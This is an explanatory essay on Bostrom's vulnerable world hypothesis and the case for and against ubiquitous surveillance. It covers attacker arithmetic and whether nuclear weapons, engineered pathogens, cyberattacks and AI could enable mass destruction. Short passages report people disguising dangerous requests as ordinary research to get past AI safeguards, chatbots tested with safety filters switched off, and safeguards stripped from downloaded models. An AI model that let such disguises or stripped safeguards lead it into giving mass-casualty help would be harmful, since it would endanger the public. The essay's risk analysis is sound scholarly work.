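# Do some dangerous technologies force ubiquitous surveillance? The argument and the decentralist reply

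## What is the argument for watching everyone, and who disputes it?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that technological progress, if it continues long enough, will give somebody the means to devastate civilisation, and that only far stronger policing and global governance than exist today could prevent the devastation. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named and developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If a technology ever let one person kill millions with ordinary materials, governments could not know in advance who would use it, and so might have to watch everyone. Critics answer that better defences, control of a few scarce materials or much narrower monitoring would protect people with less harm, and that a government able to watch everyone is also a danger.

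### Easy nukes

Bostrom starts with the history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular arrangement.

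In his telling, secrecy is the first measure to fail. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, as they actually did, and the government banned nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Spies and careless employees would leak the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves.

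The authorities would then have to go after the ingredients. They could not eliminate metal. They could confiscate batteries and window panes, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and broken glass would remain scattered around for a long time. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many more cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under a regime of paid informants, house raids, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb from the ruins.

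In this story, surveillance comes late and in its most brutal form. Much of Bostrom's later reasoning is about whether a society could prepare something better in advance.

### The hypothesis and the four types of vulnerability

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In its precise form, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilisation that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition", which is Bostrom's name for the present order. It has three features:

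- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
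- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act to a large degree out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the combined share of humanity that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza killed. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a disaster of this size would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing and world government.

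Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely, as with easy nukes. In Type-2a, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. He imagines a Cold War in which whichever superpower struck first would have come through relatively unscathed. In Type-2b, a great many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to devastation, as could happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Type-0 is an accident in which a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who judge that its benefits outweigh its harms turn out to be catastrophically wrong.

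The case for surveillance rests mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities. Watching citizens does little to stop their own government from launching a first strike, and Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic control has sometimes made wars between states worse. Controlling pollution doesn't require watching everyone, because governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an invention that made criminal organisations much easier to scale up, but in most other cases he favours global governance or greater caution.

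### The argument in six premises

Bostrom does not number his premises, and he stops short of the last one below. In full, the argument for watching everyone runs like this:

1. If technological development continues, somebody will at some point discover a means of mass destruction that individuals or small groups can easily use.
2. Some of the people able to use it would do so, and the threat of punishment would not deter them.
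3. No less intrusive measure would reliably stop them, whether secrecy, control of materials, restraint in research, better defences or a change in people's motives.
4. Preventive policing could stop them, provided that states monitor everyone and that every state takes part.
5. The warning may be too short to build such a system after the discovery, so states must have it ready beforehand.
6. The system would do less harm than the attacks it prevented.

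Therefore states should build the capacity for ubiquitous surveillance now, along with global governance strong enough to keep any of them from opting out.

Bostrom leaves premise 1 open, but says it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls a rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as they are. Nielsen writes that he implicitly held this view for most of his life and now takes Bostrom's seriously.

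To show how such a danger could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there. Once the inhabitants learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could start a blaze hot enough to break down the surrounding carbon dioxide, which would release more oxygen and spread the fire across the sands. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely it is that Earth has such a hidden vulnerability. He says the strength of the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so a reader who thinks it very unlikely still has a reason for surveillance, but a weak one.

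He supports premise 2 with a judgement about human variety, not a measurement. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Bostrom spends much of the paper defending premise 3 by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological development would mean nearly ending invention everywhere, which he counts as a catastrophe in itself. Secrecy cannot prevent rediscovery. Controlling materials works for uranium but not for glass. Changing people's motives would help very little, by his rough arithmetic. Suppose a new weapon lets an average person kill at least a million people, and the true figure is about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is then uncertain over several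 powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, the risk falls by about 5 to 10 per cent, which matches Bostrom's own estimate.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too early on two of the alternatives, though he offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies. The first is to look into the urn. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could chart the possible ones in advance, find the dangerous branches and avoid them. The chart would give warning, which would weaken premises 3 and 5, but it might also be extremely useful to an attacker. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself raise the risk by producing dangerous information. Nielsen feels tempted to prove that an easy route to ruin exists,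 but concludes that scientists ought to resist the temptation.

Ćirković's second proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes radicalises a significant fraction of it. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could create some of the people it was meant to catch. But his leading case is fictional, and Bostrom's arithmetic weakens both the proposal and the warning about surveillance, because halving or doubling the residual would change the risk little.

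### What kind of surveillance?

Premise 4 concerns ubiquitous surveillance, an extreme form of monitoring that continuously covers everyone, suspected or not. In Bostrom's version it works in real time, so that police can step in before an attack, and he illustrates it with a "freedom tag", a wearable camera and microphone. Targeted surveillance, by contrast, follows people or places that the authorities have some reason to single out. Bostrom's examples include checks on staff in certain biological laboratories and, in a footnote, a scheme that would monitor only a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". In bulk surveillance, an agency collects a whole class of records, such as the time and number of every phone call in a country, and searches them later, although it suspects hardly any of the people in them.

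He recommends starting with targeted measures but says they cover only special subsets of scenarios. In the "easy nukes" scenario, for example, a list of suspects would not help against someone the authorities had never noticed, and a search of phone or bank records would not find someone who built a bomb from things already in the house.

Premise 5 calls for haste because of a similar worst case, in which a laboratory publishes a result, a blogger explains how anybody could use it to kill on a vast scale, and the authorities have days or hours to act. Bostrom suggests that states could build the capacity in advance and hold most of it in reserve. He admits that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it.

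### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom stops at premise 6. He lists both benefits and serious dangers of surveillance and world government, and says that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He claims a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh. Futurism reported that, at a TED conference, he spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" and said he was only pointing out a possibility.

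Readers have often taken Bostrom to be recommending more than that. The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* presents him as arguing for expanded state capacity. A commenter on the essay objected that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a biotechnological black ball could kill billions in a single malicious use. The commenter is right that the claim is conditional, but states the condition too narrowly. Bostrom's summary for policymakers states that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general ability to deal with inventions that would let anyone cause mass destruction. He also says he will spend little time on the downsides because they are already well known, so the paper will look like advocacy to many readers despite its disclaimers.

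Some critics object to this way of weighing the risks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. They ask who gets to define the "humanity" that the measures protect, and fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the danger that remedies for existential threats do net harm. Both objections bear on premise 6, though neither shows that easy mass destruction is impossible. They shift the burden of proof to those who want the system built, who have to count its failures among the possible catastrophes.

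### The rival answers

The main rival programme is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced it in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes the aim as building technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without giving central authorities more power. He quotes the freedom-tag passage and replies that the centre is often itself the source of risk. Nielsen points out that Buterin and Bostrom partly agree, since Bostrom also wants protective technologies to advance faster than dangerous ones. They disagree about premise 3. Bostrom holds that faster defence cannot by itself solve the cases where destruction keeps the advantage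 even after technology has matured, while Buterin is betting that defenders can tilt the balance far enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats as open questions whether defensive acceleration is viable under light regulation and whether surveillance could reduce large-scale risks with minimal abuse or loss of privacy.

Three other alternatives to watching everyone are controlling the scarce materials and machines that a dangerous project needs, using monitoring that reveals only one agreed fact, and letting citizens watch the state in return.

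## Which properties of a technology would make preventive policing seem unavoidable?

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or private citizen has ever possessed a nuclear weapon, and governments have kept it that way without watching everybody. A weapon's power alone therefore doesn't make ubiquitous surveillance necessary. Bostrom doesn't list the properties that would, but his questions about whether police could intercept an attack and his reasons for dismissing milder measures imply eight.

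The more harm each use of a technology can cause, the fewer attacks a society can survive. Societies survive the murders that police fail to prevent because each murderer kills few people and courts can punish most murderers. If one attack could kill a billion people, punishing the attacker afterwards would protect almost nobody, and the authorities would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance.

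Skill and cost determine how many people could carry out an attack. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but Nielsen points out that the energy in them is cheap. Electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at about five cents per kilowatt-hour, and the American B83 bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. Much of the expense comes from the difficulty of making the plutonium or enriched uranium, and a new discovery could in principle make that easier.

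The availability of inputs can matter more than skill. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, who said that anyone who already had plutonium oxide and high explosives could buy the other parts of a crude bomb in a hardware store. Governments control the plutonium, so it does little harm that the other steps are easy. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, every ingredient is as common as glass, so governments have no scarce material to control.

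Police can more easily stop an attack when they can see the preparations for it. Enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, while work on a microbe can fit into an ordinary laboratory. But seeing the preparations doesn't help if they look like innocent work. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, imagines a future in which 200,000 hospitals employ perhaps a million people who engineer viruses every working day to treat cancer patients. An inspector might see the same routine even if a worker intended to kill people.

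Police have only the time between an attacker's decision and the harm to detect and stop the attack. Tips, inspections and purchase records may be enough to reveal an attack that takes a year to prepare, but police would have to be watching already to catch one that takes an afternoon.

The case for preventive policing also depends on whether the threat of punishment deters the people who could use the weapon, and whether a defence exists. Nielsen at first thought that only the laws of physics and the state of technology determined whether an easy route to ruin was possible, but he now thinks accidents of history matter too. For example, a pathogen that causes a pandemic in one population might do little in another whose immune systems can already make the right antibodies.

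One favourable property can make up for several unfavourable ones, as it does with plutonium. A technology would therefore seem to force preventive policing only if nearly all of its properties were unfavourable.

### How harm and ease trade off

In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and civilisation would clearly be vulnerable. In his "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people would need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotonnes. Well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability.

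In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people work for the same year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Only one team needs to succeed, and Bostrom thinks such a technology would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. A Type-1 vulnerability can therefore arise when it is extremely easy to do moderate harm, or moderately easy to do extreme harm.

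City-destroying bombs reach the threshold differently, through many separate attacks. In "easy nukes", nobody has to destroy more than one city, and the attackers don't have to know each other. Bostrom expects that among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy a city, for reasons that include revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He also expects the first attack to give many more people the idea.

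The five-person team in the bio-doom case deserves more attention than he gives it. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) treats the need for a group as the main reason for reassurance. An individual can have any motive, but people who work together towards mass death usually have to share an ideology, and few ideologies lead to that goal. A team that recruits, buys equipment and exchanges messages for a year also leaves evidence that ordinary investigators can follow. Targeted surveillance is much more likely to catch such a team than someone working alone, although missing one team would do far more harm.

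The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Up to that point, harm per use had risen a great deal, but causing harm had not become much easier. This is evidence against a steady increase in vulnerability, but weaker evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery, since a chart of weapons drawn in 1930 would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

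### How reliable would the police have to be?

Suppose that one person in a million, Bostrom's figure, would commit mass murder whatever the consequences. That is about 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them have the means and each tries once, the police must stop over 99.98 per cent of the attempts to keep the expected number of successes below one.

If only one person in a thousand has the means, and willing people are no more likely than others to have them, eight attackers remain. Stopping seven in eight attempts on average, or 87.5 per cent, reduces the expected number of successes to one, which still leaves a chance of roughly two in three that at least one attack succeeds. If a single success would kill billions, people might tolerate an expectation of no more than 0.01, which is about one chance in a hundred. The police would then have to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts, even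 with only eight attackers.

| Who has the means | Willing and able | Expected successes tolerated | Share of attempts to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,000 | 1 | 99.9875% |
| Everyone | 8,000 | 0.01 | 99.999875% |
| One person in 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| One person in 1,000 | 8 | 0.01 | 99.875% |

These figures are illustrative, and they leave out time. New people acquire grievances and skills every year, so a society has to keep preventing attacks. Sotos models this with two numbers: *E*, the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and *P*, the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. If *E* is 10,000 and *P* is one in ten million, the median survival time is about 700 years, but the cumulative risk reaches 1 per cent after ten years.

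Police who stopped nine attempts in ten would make both periods ten times as long. In this model, halving the share of attempts that get through doubles the median survival time. Sotos writes that nobody knows whether anything short of pervasive and perfect surveillance could bring *P* to zero.

He has some evidence for *E* but none for *P*, so he tries out different values for *P*. For *E*, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 180,000 author names that appeared on five or more articles about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He treats them as a pool of people who could exploit a future dangerous technique, and says that far fewer were engineering organisms.

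The step from 8,000 attackers to eight is weak because it assumes that people's desire to destroy is unrelated to their ability to do so. Someone who learns a skill in order to end civilisation has a *P* of 1, and in his model one such person is enough to end it at once. If a determined attacker can acquire the means with a few years of study, the number of people who have them today is a poor guide to the danger.

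### How many people want mass destruction?

Bostrom estimates that more than one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of punishment. Kallenborn and Ackerman also argue from the variety of human minds, but they are almost certain only that "at least a handful" would decide to exterminate humanity. The estimates don't really conflict, because they concern different acts. The number of willing people probably falls as the harm rises, since someone who wants to rule a territory or punish an enemy has no use for a weapon that kills everyone.

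In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) considers five kinds of agent that might press a "doomsday button": superintelligent AI, individuals with idiosyncratic motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. An agent seeking human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and place no value on its own survival. Torres says this excludes most states and political terrorists. Al-Qaeda, for example, wants to change humanity, and its suicide bombers die so that their group can live on. Some sects have killed themselves and others have wanted to destroy the world, but Torres found no notable group that aimed to do both.

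Torres finds individuals with idiosyncratic motives especially worrying because they are arguably the most numerous of the five kinds. The evidence here is thin. Torres thinks the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school massacre would have pressed the button, but nobody can check that guess.

Bostrom's argument also doesn't require agents who aim at extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a later chapter on the same subject, classifies dangerous agents by whether they want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. Achieving any of the first three goals could pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

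A few groups have had such goals. The leader of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came to believe he had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device to cause earthquakes. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that wanted to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries. Bostrom adds that al-Qaeda, like Aum, sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Al-Qaeda would therefore be a danger in the "moderately easy nukes" scenario, even if Torres is right that it would not press a doomsday button.

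Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of such groups have far exceeded their abilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) objects more directly that Bostrom fails to distinguish people who threaten destruction as a means to something else, and may accept a compromise, from people who want destruction for its own sake and won't. The second group is far smaller, and she expects its members to be less competent and less well connected. She also gives some weight to the fact that terrible attacks already seem feasible but still don't happen.

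Probably few people are both willing and able to carry out a mass-casualty attack. How much that protects civilisation depends on the damage one attack can do. If it takes hundreds of separate attackers to devastate civilisation, a world with only a handful of them is fairly safe. If one attack would kill billions, then even with only five such people, the police would have to stop 99.8 per cent of attempts in order to keep the expected number of successes at 0.01.

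Some of the danger comes from accidents, which police would miss if they looked only for people who want to cause harm. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within the decade is 99 per cent.

### Do the milder measures really fail?

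Bostrom rejects five milder measures as general solutions: giving up technological development, changing people's motives, secrecy, deterrence, and restricting materials. He shows that each would fail against some possible technology, but not that all five would fail against the same one.

Bostrom readily dismisses a general halt to invention, which hardly anyone proposes, but he takes selective restraint more seriously and supports it. For instance, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. Scientists often reply that somebody else would make the discovery anyway. Bostrom answers that if a scientist's work really made no difference to when a discovery arrived, it would be a waste of money, and that even a month's delay could matter if defenders were racing to catch up. But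 restraint requires some idea of where the danger lies, so it can't protect against a complete surprise. Bostrom has to modify his urn metaphor to allow for this foresight, giving the balls textures that hint at their colours.

His case against changing motives rests on the estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. He allows an exception for the first years after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use it and screening the staff could make a real difference. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess the people who get access to them.

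The arithmetic is sound if one accepts its assumption, but it applies to policing too. Stopping an attacker reduces the number of attacks by as much as if that attacker had never existed. If the number of attackers needed for devastation is uncertain over three to six powers of ten, a system that stops half of all attackers cuts the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. Stopping 90 per cent cuts it by about 17 to 33 per cent, and stopping 99.9 per cent by 50 to 100 per cent. Bostrom does not spell this out, though he asks for "extremely effective" policing. By his reasoning, surveillance that worked only fairly well would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile.

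The known record of secrecy is discouraging. American agencies tried and failed to stop researchers from publishing strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. When scientists debated whether to withhold certain results on bird flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to them than publication would have. Secrets are also hard to keep when many people know them. If 100 people know a secret and each has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays hidden is below 1 per cent. Bostrom admits that the record is biased, because nobody hears about the secrets that scientists have kept. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, which seems fair, though it is still worth having when a defence is on its way.

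A defence might not arrive in time, or at all. Sotos supposes that biology allows a million different attacks and that each takes a year to counter. Defenders would then be exposed for a million years, even if they found a counter to every attack. They would also have to detect each attack, develop a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease took hold.

Deterrence fails partly by definition, since the residual consists of people who would accept great harm to themselves. Penalties would still deter others, including extortionists, who want to live to spend the money, and many people who are merely curious. Nobody has measured how many attackers would remain, which is the number that matters. Deterrence does nothing about Torres's accidental button-pushers, except perhaps to make them more careful.

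Restricting materials fails in "easy nukes" because Bostrom designed the scenario that way. Real projects might require several ordinary ingredients and one rare one, as Taylor's bomb did, and controlling the rare one would be enough. Bostrom calls such restrictions a great way to reduce some kinds of threat. How far they could go in practice depends on the technology.

Partial measures look better in combination. Suppose that screening, secrecy and control of materials each cut the number of willing and able attackers to a tenth. If they work independently, together they cut it to a thousandth, and 8,000 attackers become eight. By Bostrom's arithmetic, that would remove 50 to 100 per cent of the risk, as much as a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts. Tenfold cuts would be hard to achieve, and a clever attacker who got past one measure might well get past the others. Even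 so, showing that each measure is inadequate alone does not show that a society needs to watch everyone. The argument for preventive policing holds mainly where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because the combined measures might still leave too much risk.

### Why the system would have to come first

A society that needed such policing might not have time to build it. Bostrom estimates that the surveillance system he describes would take many years to construct, plus time to win political support. That is far longer than the warning a society would get in his worst case. Agreement between countries would take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. In a note, Bostrom mentions a more hopeful precedent, the Montreal Protocol, which dealt successfully with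 ozone depletion.

The warning time could be negative, meaning that countries would have to act before the danger was clear to everyone. Some people might deny the threat, and governments might be unable to prove it without telling attackers what to do. Bostrom also suggests that a well-meant system built in calm conditions could prevent a worse one built in a panic.

The properties that make a technology dangerous also determine how much warning there would be. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies would be hard to use at first, and that it might take several years before an average person could master them. That would leave time to build at least part of a preventive policing system after the discovery. In "easy nukes", the survivors could act after the first few cities were destroyed. Bio-doom might give no such warning, because the first successful attack could kill billions.

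Bostrom's compromise, a surveillance system that states build in advance and mostly leave switched off, fits only some of these cases. If a laboratory published a dangerous result and the authorities noticed in time, they could switch the system on before anyone used the result. But if an attacker made the discovery in private, nobody would know to switch it on. To catch that attacker, the state would have to be watching everyone before it had any evidence that the weapon was possible.

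## Do any real technologies have these properties?

Nielsen calls a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it is simple, easy to follow, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. In a 2025 talk about artificial superintelligence, he said that nobody yet knows of such a recipe, but he thought several candidates plausible. These include an engineered virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects, a nuclear weapon that needs no scarce materials, and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Many researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up, which is the kind of selective restraint that Bostrom recommends.

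The table compares four real technologies on the eight properties. The entries are rough judgements. The last column treats AI as a source of expert help, so the harm depends on what somebody does with the advice.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Cyberattack | AI as expert helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per use | A city, or far more if war follows | Possibly billions of deaths | Costly, rarely deadly so far | Depends on the project |
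| Skill and cost | Very high | High, probably falling | Falling fast | Low |
| Inputs | Scarce | Mostly common in laboratories | A computer | An online model or a downloaded copy |
| Visible preparations | Large plants | Few | Few | Visible to the company online, hidden on a private machine |
| Resemblance to innocent work | Partial | Close | Close | Close |
| Time for police to act | Usually years | Weeks to years | Minutes to months | Depends on the project |
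| Deterrence | Strong for states | Weak for apocalyptic groups | Weak when attackers can hide | Depends on the user |
| Defence | Very little | Partial and slow | Partial, sometimes quick | Safeguards, which users can strip from downloaded copies |

### Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks

Nuclear weapons don't fit the profile, mainly because the materials are scarce. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, says that Ted Taylor's remarks about how simple a bomb could be prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. If somebody found an easy way to get the materials, that would quickly change. Nielsen thinks a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but one with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could not. Even a small attack might set off a war between states.

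For now, nuclear weapons are a Type-2a vulnerability rather than a Type-1, because the danger comes from governments, which still have enough warheads to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people.

Cyberattacks have almost the opposite profile. An attacker needs only a computer, can prepare in private and may strike within minutes of deciding to. Skill used to be a large obstacle, but AI is lowering it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

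Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The broadcaster WDBO reported Anthropic's conclusion that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that even one person can create threats that were not possible a year earlier. Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and it says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The report is therefore good evidence that elaborate attacks now require less skill, but it can't show how many people are taking advantage of that.

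Cyberattacks fit the profile poorly because no known attack has come anywhere near Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Economic damage alone would have to last for over a decade to reach it, and engineers can usually restore computers much sooner. Being able to find a flaw also helps defenders repair it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, which gives Anthropic's strongest models to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, has helped them secure critical software. The worrying exceptions would be cyberattacks that cause lasting physical destruction, for instance by setting off a nuclear exchange.

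### Why pathogens come closest

A pathogen that spreads can do far more harm than its maker could do directly, because each infected person may infect others. The work of making one can also look like legitimate research, which sometimes involves dangerous materials. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. People who want to misuse an AI model know how to exploit this ambiguity by disguising a dangerous task as ordinary research.

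Two things have probably protected the world so far. The first is that a pathogen able to kill billions may not be biologically possible. Nielsen accepts that nobody knows for sure, but thinks there is a considerable chance that such a pathogen is possible, because known viruses already have each of the dangerous characteristics separately and biologists are gradually getting better at engineering viruses that combine them.

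The other is that laboratory work is difficult. Biologists often talk about "tacit knowledge", know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily get from a written protocol. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) argue that the need for such knowledge is a weak protection, because the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. But the simplest misuse isn't necessarily one that could devastate civilisation, so their argument is stronger as a warning about bioterrorism in general than as evidence of a Type-1 vulnerability.

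### Can AI make anyone an expert?

AI could create a vulnerability in two ways. It could give many people expert help, so that more of those who want to cause mass destruction would be able to. It could also speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

Nielsen uses Aum Shinrikyo to illustrate the danger of making expert help widely available. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including people with scientific expertise, yet its attacks had limited success. He worries that AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

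The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory was fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading chatbots, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group was taught how to do the tasks.

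Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and there were some signs of one. Of the people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

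By Bostrom's arithmetic, the risk of devastation would rise by only about 2.5 to 5 per cent if AI increased the number of capable attackers by a factor of 1.4, but by about 17 to 33 per cent if AI increased it tenfold. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether the trial is still a good guide to what AI can do.

There are reasons to think it isn't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The advantage disappeared in a test where the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, perhaps because they no longer needed help finding it. Many people concluded from the contrast between the two studies that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill.

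Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that novices failed in the 2025 trial partly because the chatbots gave them poor advice. With colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the eight-week trial and found that the advice was often wrong. In one task, the original figures suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them (21 per cent) had then succeeded. The new analysis found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, though the study doesn't show that novices would now succeed.

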